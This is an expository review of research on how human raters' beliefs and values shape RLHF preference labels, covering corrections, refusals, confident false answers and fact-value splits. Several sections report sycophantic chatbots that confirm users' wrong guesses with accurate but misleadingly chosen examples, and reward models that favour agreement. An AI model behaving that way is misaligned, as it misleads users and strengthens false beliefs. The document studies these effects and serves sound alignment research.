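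A rater comparing a response that hedges about the sunspot statement with one that accepts it might not notice the hedge. The rater would then choose based on something else, probably the quality of the search terms. The label wouldn't be contaminated in the usual sense, since the rater may have no mistaken belief about sunspots, but it wouldn't train the reward model to favor corrections.

It is uncertain whether raters would overlook the hedge in a real comparison. The crowdworkers read one response at a time, and seeing it beside another that disputes the statement might make the disagreement obvious. The accuracy question should also have made the crowdworkers more careful, and ordinary raters don't get that warning. However, many people on Prolific have evaluated AI before. The researchers count this as a limitation because they wanted the crowdworkers to represent students, but it makes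 them a better stand-in for raters.

The study can't show whether the user's claim itself persuaded anyone, because the crowdworkers gave their first accuracy rating after seeing the statement presented as the user's. That rating already reflects any influence the claim had.

The experiment also included no true statements, so it is unclear whether explicit refutation made people better at judging what is true or only more doubtful of whatever it refuted. A model that wrongly refuted a true statement might have changed their beliefs just as much. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people rated news headlines before and after reading deceptive explanations by an AI. The explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones, and accuracy fell by 14 percentage points.

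There was also no group that rated the statements twice without reading a response in between. People who give an extreme guess often move towards the middle when asked again, which could look like a small correction. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) avoids both problems. It used true and false statements on topics such as immigration and inflation, and included a control group who saw three other participants' ratings and reasons before rating the statement again.

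### When the correction is the whole conversation

Corrections can work much better when the AI is built to correct a belief and the conversation focuses on it. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), participants with misconceptions about psychology talked to an AI designed to correct their strongest one, read a textbook passage, or had a neutral dialogue with an AI. With prior beliefs accounted for, belief in the misconception was 26.8 points lower after the textbook than after the neutral dialogue, and another 9.8 points lower after the correcting AI.

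The neutral dialogue shows that talking to an AI and rating the belief again can't explain the whole drop. The comparison with the search-term study is loose because the beliefs and scales differ. Still, the size of the effect suggests that many people who hold a misconception will give it up when the correction is hard to miss. It doesn't show whether they would notice two lines of correction in a list of study resources.

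Even a focused correction can seem less effective than it is if some of the "false" claims are partly true. In one condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, average belief fell by 10.2 points on a 100-point scale, but by 12.2 points among participants whose theory had been labelled false or mostly false. The same problem could affect the search-term study, because some of the exam questions behind its statements are known to have wrong answer keys. The study used only five statements per language, so one wrong label would noticeably affect the results.

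### Stronger belief without a false sentence

A response can also strengthen a false belief without containing anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, and the first sequence was 2-4-6. Participants told a chatbot their best guess and how confident they were, then received another sequence that fitted the rule. They guessed three times.

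Many people faced with 2-4-6 guess something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by two". A chatbot that wants to be agreeable can reply with 8-10-12. This follows the true rule, so the reply is accurate, but it also fits the wrong guess. How much it should raise the participant's confidence depends on how the chatbot chose it. Write h for the guess and d for receiving a sequence that fits the guess. Bayes' rule gives the confidence the participant should have afterwards:

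P(h | d) = P(d | h)P(h) / [P(d | h)P(h) + P(d | not h)P(not h)]

Suppose the participant starts at 50%, and a random sequence of even numbers would fit the guess one time in ten. If the chatbot picks sequences at random, P(d | h) is 1 and P(d | not h) is 0.1, so confidence should rise to about 91%. If it picks sequences to suit the guess, it will send a fitting one whether the guess is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and confidence should stay at 50%. A participant who mistakenly assumes the selected sequences are random will still rise to about 91%, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

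The results broadly fit this account. Batista and Griffiths compared GPT-5.1 without special instructions to versions that chose sequences in particular ways.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | +9.5 | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | +5.4 | 5.9% |
| To contradict the guess | −20.6 | 14.1% |
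| At random from a list | −56.8 | 29.5% |

People whose guesses the chatbot contradicted became less confident, but they weren't significantly more likely to find the rule than people whose guesses it confirmed. As with the financial misconceptions, people could lose confidence in a wrong belief without acquiring the right one. The random sequences had the largest effect on both confidence and finding the rule, although 16.1% of participants who received them never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

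Fact-checking won't reveal this problem to raters, because 8-10-12 fits the rule. The choice of example is misleading, but a rater can see that only by knowing the rule and considering which other examples the chatbot could have sent.

### Beliefs and ratings in the same study

*Invisible Saboteurs* comes closest to providing the missing evidence on how beliefs relate to ratings. Its 24 students each worked on fixing faulty machine-learning models with two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Before and after each task, they judged 12 statements about the possible faults on a slider from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their answers improved less with the agreeable chatbot, by an estimated 21.6 points on a score that rewards confidence in correct beliefs, though the difference varied with how often the students already used AI.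 The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the main effect was on how strongly the students held them.

The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said afterwards that they had noticed no difference. They achieved about 49% of the possible improvement in the models with the correcting chatbot, compared with 5% with the agreeable one. Correction improved the students' beliefs and work, but their ratings of the correcting chatbot were not clearly higher, although a study of 24 people could miss a modest difference.

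*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people gave a chatbot lower ratings when it was told to value accuracy over agreement. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They rated their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion. Opinion ratings changed in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the version with no special instructions. People also gave the accuracy-first version lower average scores for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

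Policy opinions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so these scores don't show that people preferred falsehoods. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately, on factual questions that the participants never saw. The instructions changed both whether the chatbot disagreed and how it expressed disagreement, so Naveed and Fain couldn't tell which of the two people disliked.

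## Preferring an answer that is false

When raters choose a false response that they could have recognized as false, there are three possible explanations. They may not have noticed the error. They may have noticed it but cared more about something else, such as getting an answer at all. Or they may have thought they were being asked which response they liked, and so given little weight to accuracy.

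### Told that one answer is false

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) told participants about the error. They recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and showed each person five pairs of ChatGPT responses. They asked participants to select the response they preferred and gave no other standard for choosing.

In Experiments C and D, the user's question concerned an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. One response said that ChatGPT might not know the answer, and the other confidently gave a false one. The instructions explained this, so anyone who noticed the admission could work out that the other response was false. In Experiment D, after the participant chose a response, the rejected one disappeared, and the participant had to say whether a sentence in the chosen one was true or false. Anyone who got this wrong had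 to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

Experiments A and B compared a plain-text response with a version of the same response that showed true statements in bold and underlined, and false ones in grey and crossed out. Experiment B added a follow-up question like the one in D, with a third option for statements that weren't factual.

| Experiment | People | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: marked or unmarked text | 74 | 370 | 223 (60.3%) chose unmarked |
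| B: the same, with a follow-up question | 75 | 375 | 192 (51.2%) chose unmarked |
| C: false answer or admission of ignorance | 71 | 355 | 247 (69.6%) chose the false answer |
| D: the same, with a follow-up question | 80 | 400 | 273 (68.25%) chose the false answer |

The follow-up questions in Experiment D help show whether people had noticed the falsehood. People classified the sentence correctly 117 times out of 127 (92%) after choosing the admission of ignorance, and 232 times out of 273 (85%) after choosing the false answer. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates. Among the choices followed by a correct classification, 232 out of 349 (66%) were still for the false answer. Some correct classifications were probably lucky guesses, but allowing for those lowers the figure only to about 64%.

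Unnoticed errors therefore explain little of this result. The follow-up question came after the choice, so a participant could have picked a response at a glance and realised only later that it was false. But from the second pair onwards, everyone knew the question was coming and had a reason to check whether a response was false before choosing it.

The participants were never offered a true answer to the user's question. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could choose a paragraph explaining the facts, and they usually did. The two results are compatible if people prefer a true answer to a false one, but would rather have a false answer than no answer.

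### How certain the 68% is

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues tested each result as if every choice had come from a different person. But 80 people made the 400 choices in Experiment D, and someone who likes confident answers will probably pick them more than once. The number of independent choices that such data are worth is roughly

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of choices, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. With five choices each, 400 choices are worth 400 if ρ is 0 and only 80 if ρ is 1. The margin of error around the 68% grows from about 5 points to about 10. A majority for the false answer survives even this worst case, with a p-value of about 0.001 instead of the published value below 0.00001. The preference for unmarked text in Experiment A might not survive, since its p-value would rise from 0.00008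 to about 0.08.

The problem is worse for subgroups. In Experiment D, people with bachelor's degrees chose the false answer 76% of the time, compared with 16% for people with graduate degrees and 10% for those who had finished only high school. Each person made five choices, so the graduate figure comes from about nine people and the high-school figure from two, although the published test makes the difference look overwhelming. The education table also adds up to 404 choices instead of 400.

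### Marked text and inattentive readers

Experiments A and B show more about layout than about truth, because both versions contained the same false statements. Participants who chose the unmarked version were choosing clean text over text full of underlining and crossing-out, and participants commented that it looked neater. The unmarked version lost most of its lead in Experiment B, where the marked version also showed the answers to the follow-up question.

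People who had that answer key on the screen still got the question wrong 26% of the time, only slightly less than the 30% for people without it, so quite a few participants probably weren't reading closely. It is unclear how this affected Experiments C and D, because random clicking would pull the share choosing the false answer towards 50%, but people who skimmed may have picked whichever response looked more like an answer.

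### What "prefer" asks for

Participants in Experiment D chose the false answer in two-thirds of cases. Yet on average they rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and the importance of it providing information "even if it is incorrect" at 1.25.

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they value healthy food and then choose junk food. By this explanation, participants cared about accuracy, but something else outweighed it in the moment. They may also have been answering two different questions, since a person can find a made-up answer more satisfying to read and still think that chatbots shouldn't make things up. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because every participant got the same question about preference. A study could test this by randomly assigning some people to choose the response that ChatGPT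 should learn from. If most of them chose the admission of ignorance, the wording of the question would explain much of the 68%.

The wording also affects how far the result applies to real preference data. Anthropic instructed its crowdworkers to reward honesty, whereas ChatGPT users who pick the better of two responses get no such instructions. Experiments C and D are closer to the users' situation.

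### Rating accuracy and satisfaction separately

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 participants about accuracy and satisfaction separately. Each participant saw 18 responses to general-knowledge questions. Half of the answers were true and half were false, and in four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals. Nobody told the participants until the end that any answers were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response on a scale of 1 to 5, and the accuracy of every response except the refusals.

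People rated false answers about 0.8 points lower than true ones for accuracy and about 0.75 points lower for satisfaction. They were much less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. Average satisfaction was about 3 for false answers but 1.2 to 1.9 for refusals, depending on how often refusals occurred and whether they included a reason.

This is the same ranking as in Experiments C and D, but the explanation may be different. In the published averages, false answers scored about 3.1 for perceived accuracy, just above the middle of the scale. Many participants evidently half believed them, so unnoticed errors could account for much of their lead over refusals. Nahar and colleagues have released their data, so a stricter test could check whether answers that a participant rated "not at all accurate" still satisfied that person more than refusals did.

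Refusals that gave a reason, such as not having found enough information, scored higher than those that gave none (1.91 against 1.23), but only when refusals were rare. Refusals had no significant effect on how people rated the AI system as a whole. Preference data would not show this tolerance, because it records judgments of single responses.

Other work suggests that some people penalize an AI more than others do for not answering. *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, quotes one user who found "I don't know" very useful and another who would go to Google instead. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make financial decisions with an AI that sometimes withheld its advice. People who considered themselves experts became more likely to accept the advice they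 did get, while others tended to become less likely. Neither study included a comparison between a refusal and a false answer.

What a task rewards can also affect whether people accept false answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people AI advice on questions designed so that the AI would be wrong. With the advice available, participants almost stopped saying they didn't know, and they were right about a third as often as without it. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants followed the advice less and gave more correct answers. The participants were answering questions rather than rating responses, but the result makes it plausible that raters would also reject more falsehoods if the task rewarded them for it.

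### What a factual error costs

Refusals also came out worst when Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, estimated how much various errors lower a response's score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a formula to the results:

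score ≈ b₀ − (b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + b₁₀e₁₀)

Each e is 1 if the text contains that kind of error and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the number of points that error takes off the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

Factual errors may have lowered the quality scores only slightly because the scorers missed some of them. One group marked the errors and another scored the quality, so the small effect does not show that people saw the errors and forgave them. The markers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable marks tend to make errors appear to lower scores less than they do.

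The fitting method, Lasso regression, lowers the estimates further by pulling every b towards zero, most strongly for rare errors. In its usual form, with the setting that Hosking and colleagues chose, an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the rating by about a full point to get a b other than zero. This probably explains why harmful content seemed not to affect ratings.

Another of their tests suggests that raters struggle to judge truth separately from quality. The researchers showed some responses under the wrong prompt, which made good answers appear off topic without making their facts any less true. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these responses, even though the instructions told them to mark factual errors regardless of what the prompt said.

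More recent ratings also reflect qualities other than truth. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. Beforehand, these people had rated the importance of "factual and informative" responses at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Yet among responses to the same prompt, length had the strongest link to the rating. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher, while a similar increase in refusals and disclaimers went with a score about 2.1 points lower.

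People also judged longer responses to be more factual and informative. The longer responses may have been more informative, but Chen and colleagues didn't check whether they were true. The ratings therefore show a preference for length, which false responses can have as easily as true ones, but not a preference for falsehoods.

### How confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether the tone of a response affects which errors people notice. They instructed AI models to write either in a cautious and uncertain way or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked the errors without seeing these instructions. For comparison, the researchers marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

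The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The cautious responses provide the clearest evidence that tone was responsible. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in more of these than of the responses written under no special instruction, while the researchers marked errors in fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. If the researchers had merely been stricter than the crowdworkers, both groups' marks should have moved in the same direction.

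The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard, because the researchers had a hypothesis to test and could probably guess from a response's tone which instruction had produced it. Still, this experiment gives better evidence than *Fool Me, Fool Me* that errors go unnoticed, because it compares the errors raters marked with those the researchers found.

Assertive responses also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Tone alone doesn't explain this correlation. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and some other cautious responses avoided the question. When a prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model's response included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and instructions for making ordinary gin. Raters had good reason to give such a response a low score. The instruction to be assertive raised scores only slightly.

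### When a response confidently repeats the user's claim

Hosking and colleagues varied the confidence of the response, not the prompt. But a response can repeat a tentative claim from the prompt with more confidence than the user had. Suppose a user writes, "I think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." One response is "Yes, it is clearly visible as a thin line." The other is "It's probably too narrow to see, though I'm not certain."

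The false response now has two advantages. It matches the user's belief, and it is more assertive. Counting both in Sharma and colleagues' formula, other things being equal, gives the false response a chance of winning of

σ(α_match + α_assertive − α_truth)

If all three weights were 0.24, about the largest the researchers found, raters would prefer the false response 56% of the time. If the correction were written just as assertively, this would fall to 50%. Reward models are unlikely to remove the advantage of agreement, since they favour agreeable responses about as much as people do, according to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

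The formula assumes that the two advantages add up, which may be wrong. Their combined effect could be larger than the sum if a rater who reads the claim first from the user and then from the chatbot treats the chatbot as a second source, although it only repeated the first. It could also be smaller if a bold repetition draws attention to a claim that the rater would otherwise have overlooked. An experiment to test this would have to vary both whether the prompt asserts the claim and how firmly the false response states it.

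The list of errors that Hosking and colleagues gave to crowdworkers could also lead them to penalize corrections. One error on the list was misrepresenting or changing information from the request. A response that corrects the Great Wall claim does change what the user said, so a rater who believes the claim could mark this as an error and find no error in the response that repeats it. The list also included being factually incorrect "regardless of what the request said", but only a rater who knows that the Wall can't be seen from the Moon could use this item to catch the false response.

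## Judging what is true and judging what is acceptable

A user tells a chatbot that the mushrooms in the garden are chanterelles and asks for a recipe. Response A gives the recipe. Response B first advises having the mushrooms identified. Chanterelles are edible but have poisonous lookalikes, so a rater comparing the responses has to make a factual judgment about how likely the user is to be right and a value judgment about how much a quick recipe is worth against the risk of poisoning. The rater's single answer combines the two judgments.

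Suppose that all raters value the possible outcomes like this:

| | The mushrooms are chanterelles | They are something else |
|---|---|---|
| Response A (recipe) | 1 | −10 |
| Response B (identify first) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Write p for how likely a rater thinks the claim is after reading the prompt. On average, response A is worth p − 10(1 − p), so the rater prefers it when

p − 10(1 − p) > 0.6

This simplifies to 11p > 10.6, so p must exceed about 0.964. The recipe is worth 0.78 to a rater who puts p at 0.98, so that rater chooses A, but it is worth −0.10 to a rater who puts p at 0.90, who chooses B. The two raters have the same values, but a developer who sees only their choices might conclude that one of them cares more about safety.

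It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that raters who give the same label agree. Suppose another rater puts the probability that the recipe is safe at 0.90, but thinks a poisoning would be less serious and values that outcome at −2. The recipe's expected value is then 0.7, so this rater also chooses A. The rater at 0.98 gave the same label, although the two differ in both beliefs and values.

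A prompt can change a rater's choice even when the rater reasons well. A belief of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the user is right, and the threshold of 0.964 means odds of 26.5 to 1. Suppose the user adds, "I pick them here every year." If the rater thinks that people who are right are three times as likely to write this as people who are wrong, the odds rise to 27 to 1 and the rater switches to A.

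Nobody rating the responses can inspect the mushrooms, but a rater can still be wrong about how many of the people who send a message like this one really have chanterelles. That share matters because the trained chatbot will answer all of them. If it is 95%, the recipe is worth 0.45 on average and B is the better response. The rater who put the probability at 0.98 has then overestimated how well users identify mushrooms, a factual error that can't be seen from the label.

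*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* adds beliefs to the formula for preferences. Its raters judge a self-driving car, and the belief concerns how well the car will drive after training. A rater who expects skilful driving may prefer a short road along a cliff to a longer, safer one. If the trained car turns out to be clumsy, that preference sends it over the edge. The same approach gives a formula for the mushrooms:

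P(A preferred to B) = σ(α[p − 10(1 − p) − 0.6])

Here α measures how reliably raters choose the response they value more. If α is 1, a rater with p = 0.98 chooses the recipe about 54% of the time, and a rater with p = 0.90 chooses it about 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model does not include p, so it must treat this difference as random variation.

### Reporting facts and applying rules

The mushroom example assumes that people combine facts and values by a formula. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people reach the same verdict when they report facts as when they apply a rule to those facts. They wrote four rules, each banning anything with at least one of three features.

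| Dataset | Features that break the rule | Drop in violations when people judged the rule directly |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (photos of outfits) | A lot of bare skin; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirts | Under 8 points |
| Meal (photos of food) | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet (photos of dogs) | Large; poorly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
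| Comment (posts from online forums) | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each dataset had 2,000 items. For each item, 20 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk said whether each of the three features was present, without hearing about any rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person marked at least one feature. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. The rule depends only on the features, so both methods should give the same result.

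In all four datasets, people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The counting method could account for part of this gap, since a single careless "yes" to any of three questions counted as a violation. But people who knew the rule also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

The researchers tested some other explanations. They told another group what the features were for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", but didn't give them the rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged the rule. On a sample of the items, asking about complying with the rule instead of breaking it made no significant difference.

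Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people worry more about wrongly reporting a violation than about misdescribing a photo, because a false report could harm someone. Balagopalan said in *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, that the team had not explicitly tested why the gap occurs.

Their explanation works like the mushroom threshold. Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that a skirt counts as short. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should say "short" whenever the chance is above 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the person should report a violation only when the chance is above 67%. At 60%, the person would therefore call the skirt short but say that it doesn't break the rule. This doesn't fully explain why people who knew the rule marked fewer features, unless they saw marking a feature as part of the accusation.

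The researchers then trained models to predict violations from each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of whether the rule was broken. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as the drop from adding 20% to 40% random error to the labels, or from removing at least half of the training data. The results varied more for comments than for images.

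### From dress codes to chatbots

The study gives good evidence that people can make judgments that are inconsistent with their own answers to the factual questions those judgments depend on. A developer therefore can't assume that a rater who prefers the recipe would say the mushrooms are chanterelles. The developer also can't expect to reproduce the ratings people would give directly by collecting their factual answers and applying a rule to them.

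The size of the gap is a poor guide to chatbot ratings, because the forum comments are the closest match to chatbot output and had one of the smaller gaps. When the researchers tested items one by one, they found a significant difference for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. Up to 5% of items could show a significant difference by chance alone, so the evidence for text comes from the average over 2,000 comments, and we can infer little from it about any particular comment.

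Most of the features were also matters of degree, such as how large a dog must be to count as "large". Whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is more clear-cut. None of the items included a user's claim about the item, so the study can't show whether such a claim would have changed anyone's answer.

The gap might even run in different directions for different prompts. People in the study tended to give the benefit of the doubt to whoever the rule would affect. A rater who does this for a chatbot's user might want to be very sure the user is wrong about the Great Wall before supporting a response that says so. With the mushrooms, the same concern for the user would lead the rater to favor the warning. Researchers could test this by asking one group of raters whether the claims in a set of prompts are true, and another group whether a good response would correct them.

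### What developers want ratings for

Whether a developer should overrule a mistaken rater depends partly on the rater's role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, raters apply the developers' judgments to cases the developers have no time to decide. A good rater chooses what the developers would have chosen, and the developers can overrule any rater who doesn't. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its developers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences". They also counted it against applicants for the rating job if they agreed with the developers less than 75% of the time.

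Under the evidence model, raters supply information that the developers lack. This information can be about the world, which calls for raters who know the subject, or about what a community believes, which calls for a representative sample. According to Coyne, Anthropic's early work fits this model because the company mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The crowdworkers' low agreement with Anthropic's researchers would then matter less than it would have at OpenAI.

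Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public. Their decisions count whether or not the developers agree.

Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy and gives the example of a medication dose. He allows developers to settle factual questions by majority vote. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority is more reliable than one person if each voter is independently right more than half the time. Popular misconceptions can break that condition. Voting then makes the answer less reliable, and expertise matters more than the number of voters.

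The authority model gives raters a say over what a chatbot should do, but not over facts such as whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so it allows their factual mistakes to be corrected. A representative who chooses the recipe because she overestimates how often people identify mushrooms correctly has not decided that poisonings are acceptable. Telling her the true rate would respect her authority because it would help her get the outcome she wants.

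Some prompts require raters to judge both what is true and what is acceptable. Coyne asks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact to be judged on evidence, but whether a chatbot should say so is a decision about how it ought to behave, which Coyne would leave to representatives of the public. A single preference label combines the two judgments. If raters prefer the response that declines, a developer can't tell whether they dispute the result or want chatbots to stay out of politics.

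Raters may not know which role they have. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whose idea of helpfulness to use. Coyne suggests that vague instructions like these may partly explain why raters often disagree, and he leaves open whether they also contribute to sycophancy. For factual questions, he proposes wording such as "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" He offers no experiment showing that this wording changes the answers.

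### Labels without a preference

All three models assume that raters have a judgment to report, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some raters have none. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no real opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

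Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, the dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases of someone giving the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another asked whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find in an outdoor game) and rated the same accurate answer 89 and 15.

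The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including seven of the eight about factual questions. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced on one reading and evasive on the next.

The factual cases may have been misclassified. When a factual answer was clearly good, the researchers inferred that the rater had no real basis for scoring it differently. But the person who asked about geocaches might have believed the answer the first time and doubted it the second. In the mushroom example, a drop in belief from 0.98 to 0.90 reverses the choice while the rater's values stay the same. We can't tell from the two scores alone whether the rater had no preference, changed their belief, or clicked carelessly.

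Missing knowledge may explain another example from Ghafouri and colleagues. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The researchers attribute this to the wording, but the wording was technical, and someone who didn't know what boron does in a reactor might not have realised that the requests were alike.

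The researchers recommend repeating some items and rewording others to find unreliable ratings, then giving less weight to people whose answers change. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores on average, which the researchers take as a sign of systematic bias. The difference could partly be an effect of the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers say it is still unknown whether this filtering produces better reward models.

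Consistency checks would not catch a firmly held false belief. A rater who is certain that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will choose the same response every time, no matter how the developers word or order the question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend training on genuine preferences, and under their scheme this rater's choices would look like genuine preferences. Filtering out inconsistent answers could raise the share of labels affected by false beliefs if people with mistaken beliefs answer more consistently than people who are unsure.

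### How much disagreement is factual

Better information would settle most disagreements between raters if those disagreements were about facts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people rated each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which they had at most slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The table shows the most common causes.

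| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Errors played a part in about one in seven disagreements in MultiPref and one in four in HelpSteer2, or between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that people may miss an error, or may see it and disagree about how much it matters, so even these disagreements need not be about facts. On these figures, giving raters better information would leave most disagreements unresolved.

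Factual disagreements can also be classified under other causes. In one example, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response corrected the assumption, while the other said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression. The researchers attributed the disagreement between raters to the responses' different ways of refusing, but a rater's choice could easily depend on whether they accepted the assumption.

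Disagreements also reveal nothing about errors that raters share, so the share of disagreements that involve errors is a poor measure of contamination.

Raters sometimes seem to disagree about a fact when both sides are right. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Raters who choose different years may know the same history but understand the question differently.

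Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians whether each response was acceptable instead of which was best, so that raters could accept more than one. Each of 107 prompts had three responses and three raters. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one response. They call this a hidden consensus that choosing a single best response would discard.

Chance alone could explain the 79%. Raters accepted about 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The result shows that people accept several answers when allowed to, but it isn't evidence that they agree on which ones. The study also excluded factually incoherent prompts, so it provides little evidence about false claims.

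If raters were asked which responses are acceptable, a rater who is nearly sure that the mushrooms are chanterelles could accept both, and the developer would learn that this rater doesn't object to the warning. But if a rater rejected the recipe, the developer still couldn't tell whether the reason was doubt about the claim or great fear of poisoning.

### Asking about facts and values separately

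Coyne proposes splitting the rating into separate dimensions and collecting each in the way that suits it. For the mushrooms, a developer could replace the single choice with three questions:

- Out of 100 people who send this message, how many have chanterelles?
- Which response is better if the mushrooms are chanterelles, and which is better if they are not?
- How sure would you need to be that they are chanterelles before you preferred the recipe?

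The raters at 0.98 and 0.90 would disagree only about how many people have real chanterelles. Both would prefer the recipe if the mushrooms were chanterelles and the warning if they weren't, and both would want to be about 96% sure before choosing the recipe. The developer could then replace their guesses at that number with an estimate from people who check what foragers bring home.

Raters need to be asked whether the claim in the prompt is true. Many rating schemes ask instead whether the response is accurate, but a good chanterelle recipe contains no false statement, even if the mushrooms the user calls chanterelles are poisonous. That recipe and a response that questions the identification could both get full marks for accuracy.

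Separate questions can also reveal disagreements that a single choice hides. Suppose some raters are experienced foragers who assign the claim a probability of 0.99 and value a poisoning at −30. Others assign it 0.85 but think the worst outcome is a stomach ache, which they value at −1. The recipe is worth about 0.7 to both groups, so everyone chooses it over the warning. If they all learn that the true probability is 0.95, the foragers switch to the warning and the others stay with the recipe. The two groups had agreed only because their mistaken beliefs offset their different values.

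Coyne doesn't settle how developers should combine the separate answers. In the mushroom example, adding an accuracy score to a preference score would be wrong, because the chance that the claim is true determines how much each of the two conditional preferences should count. There may be no formula this simple for other prompts.

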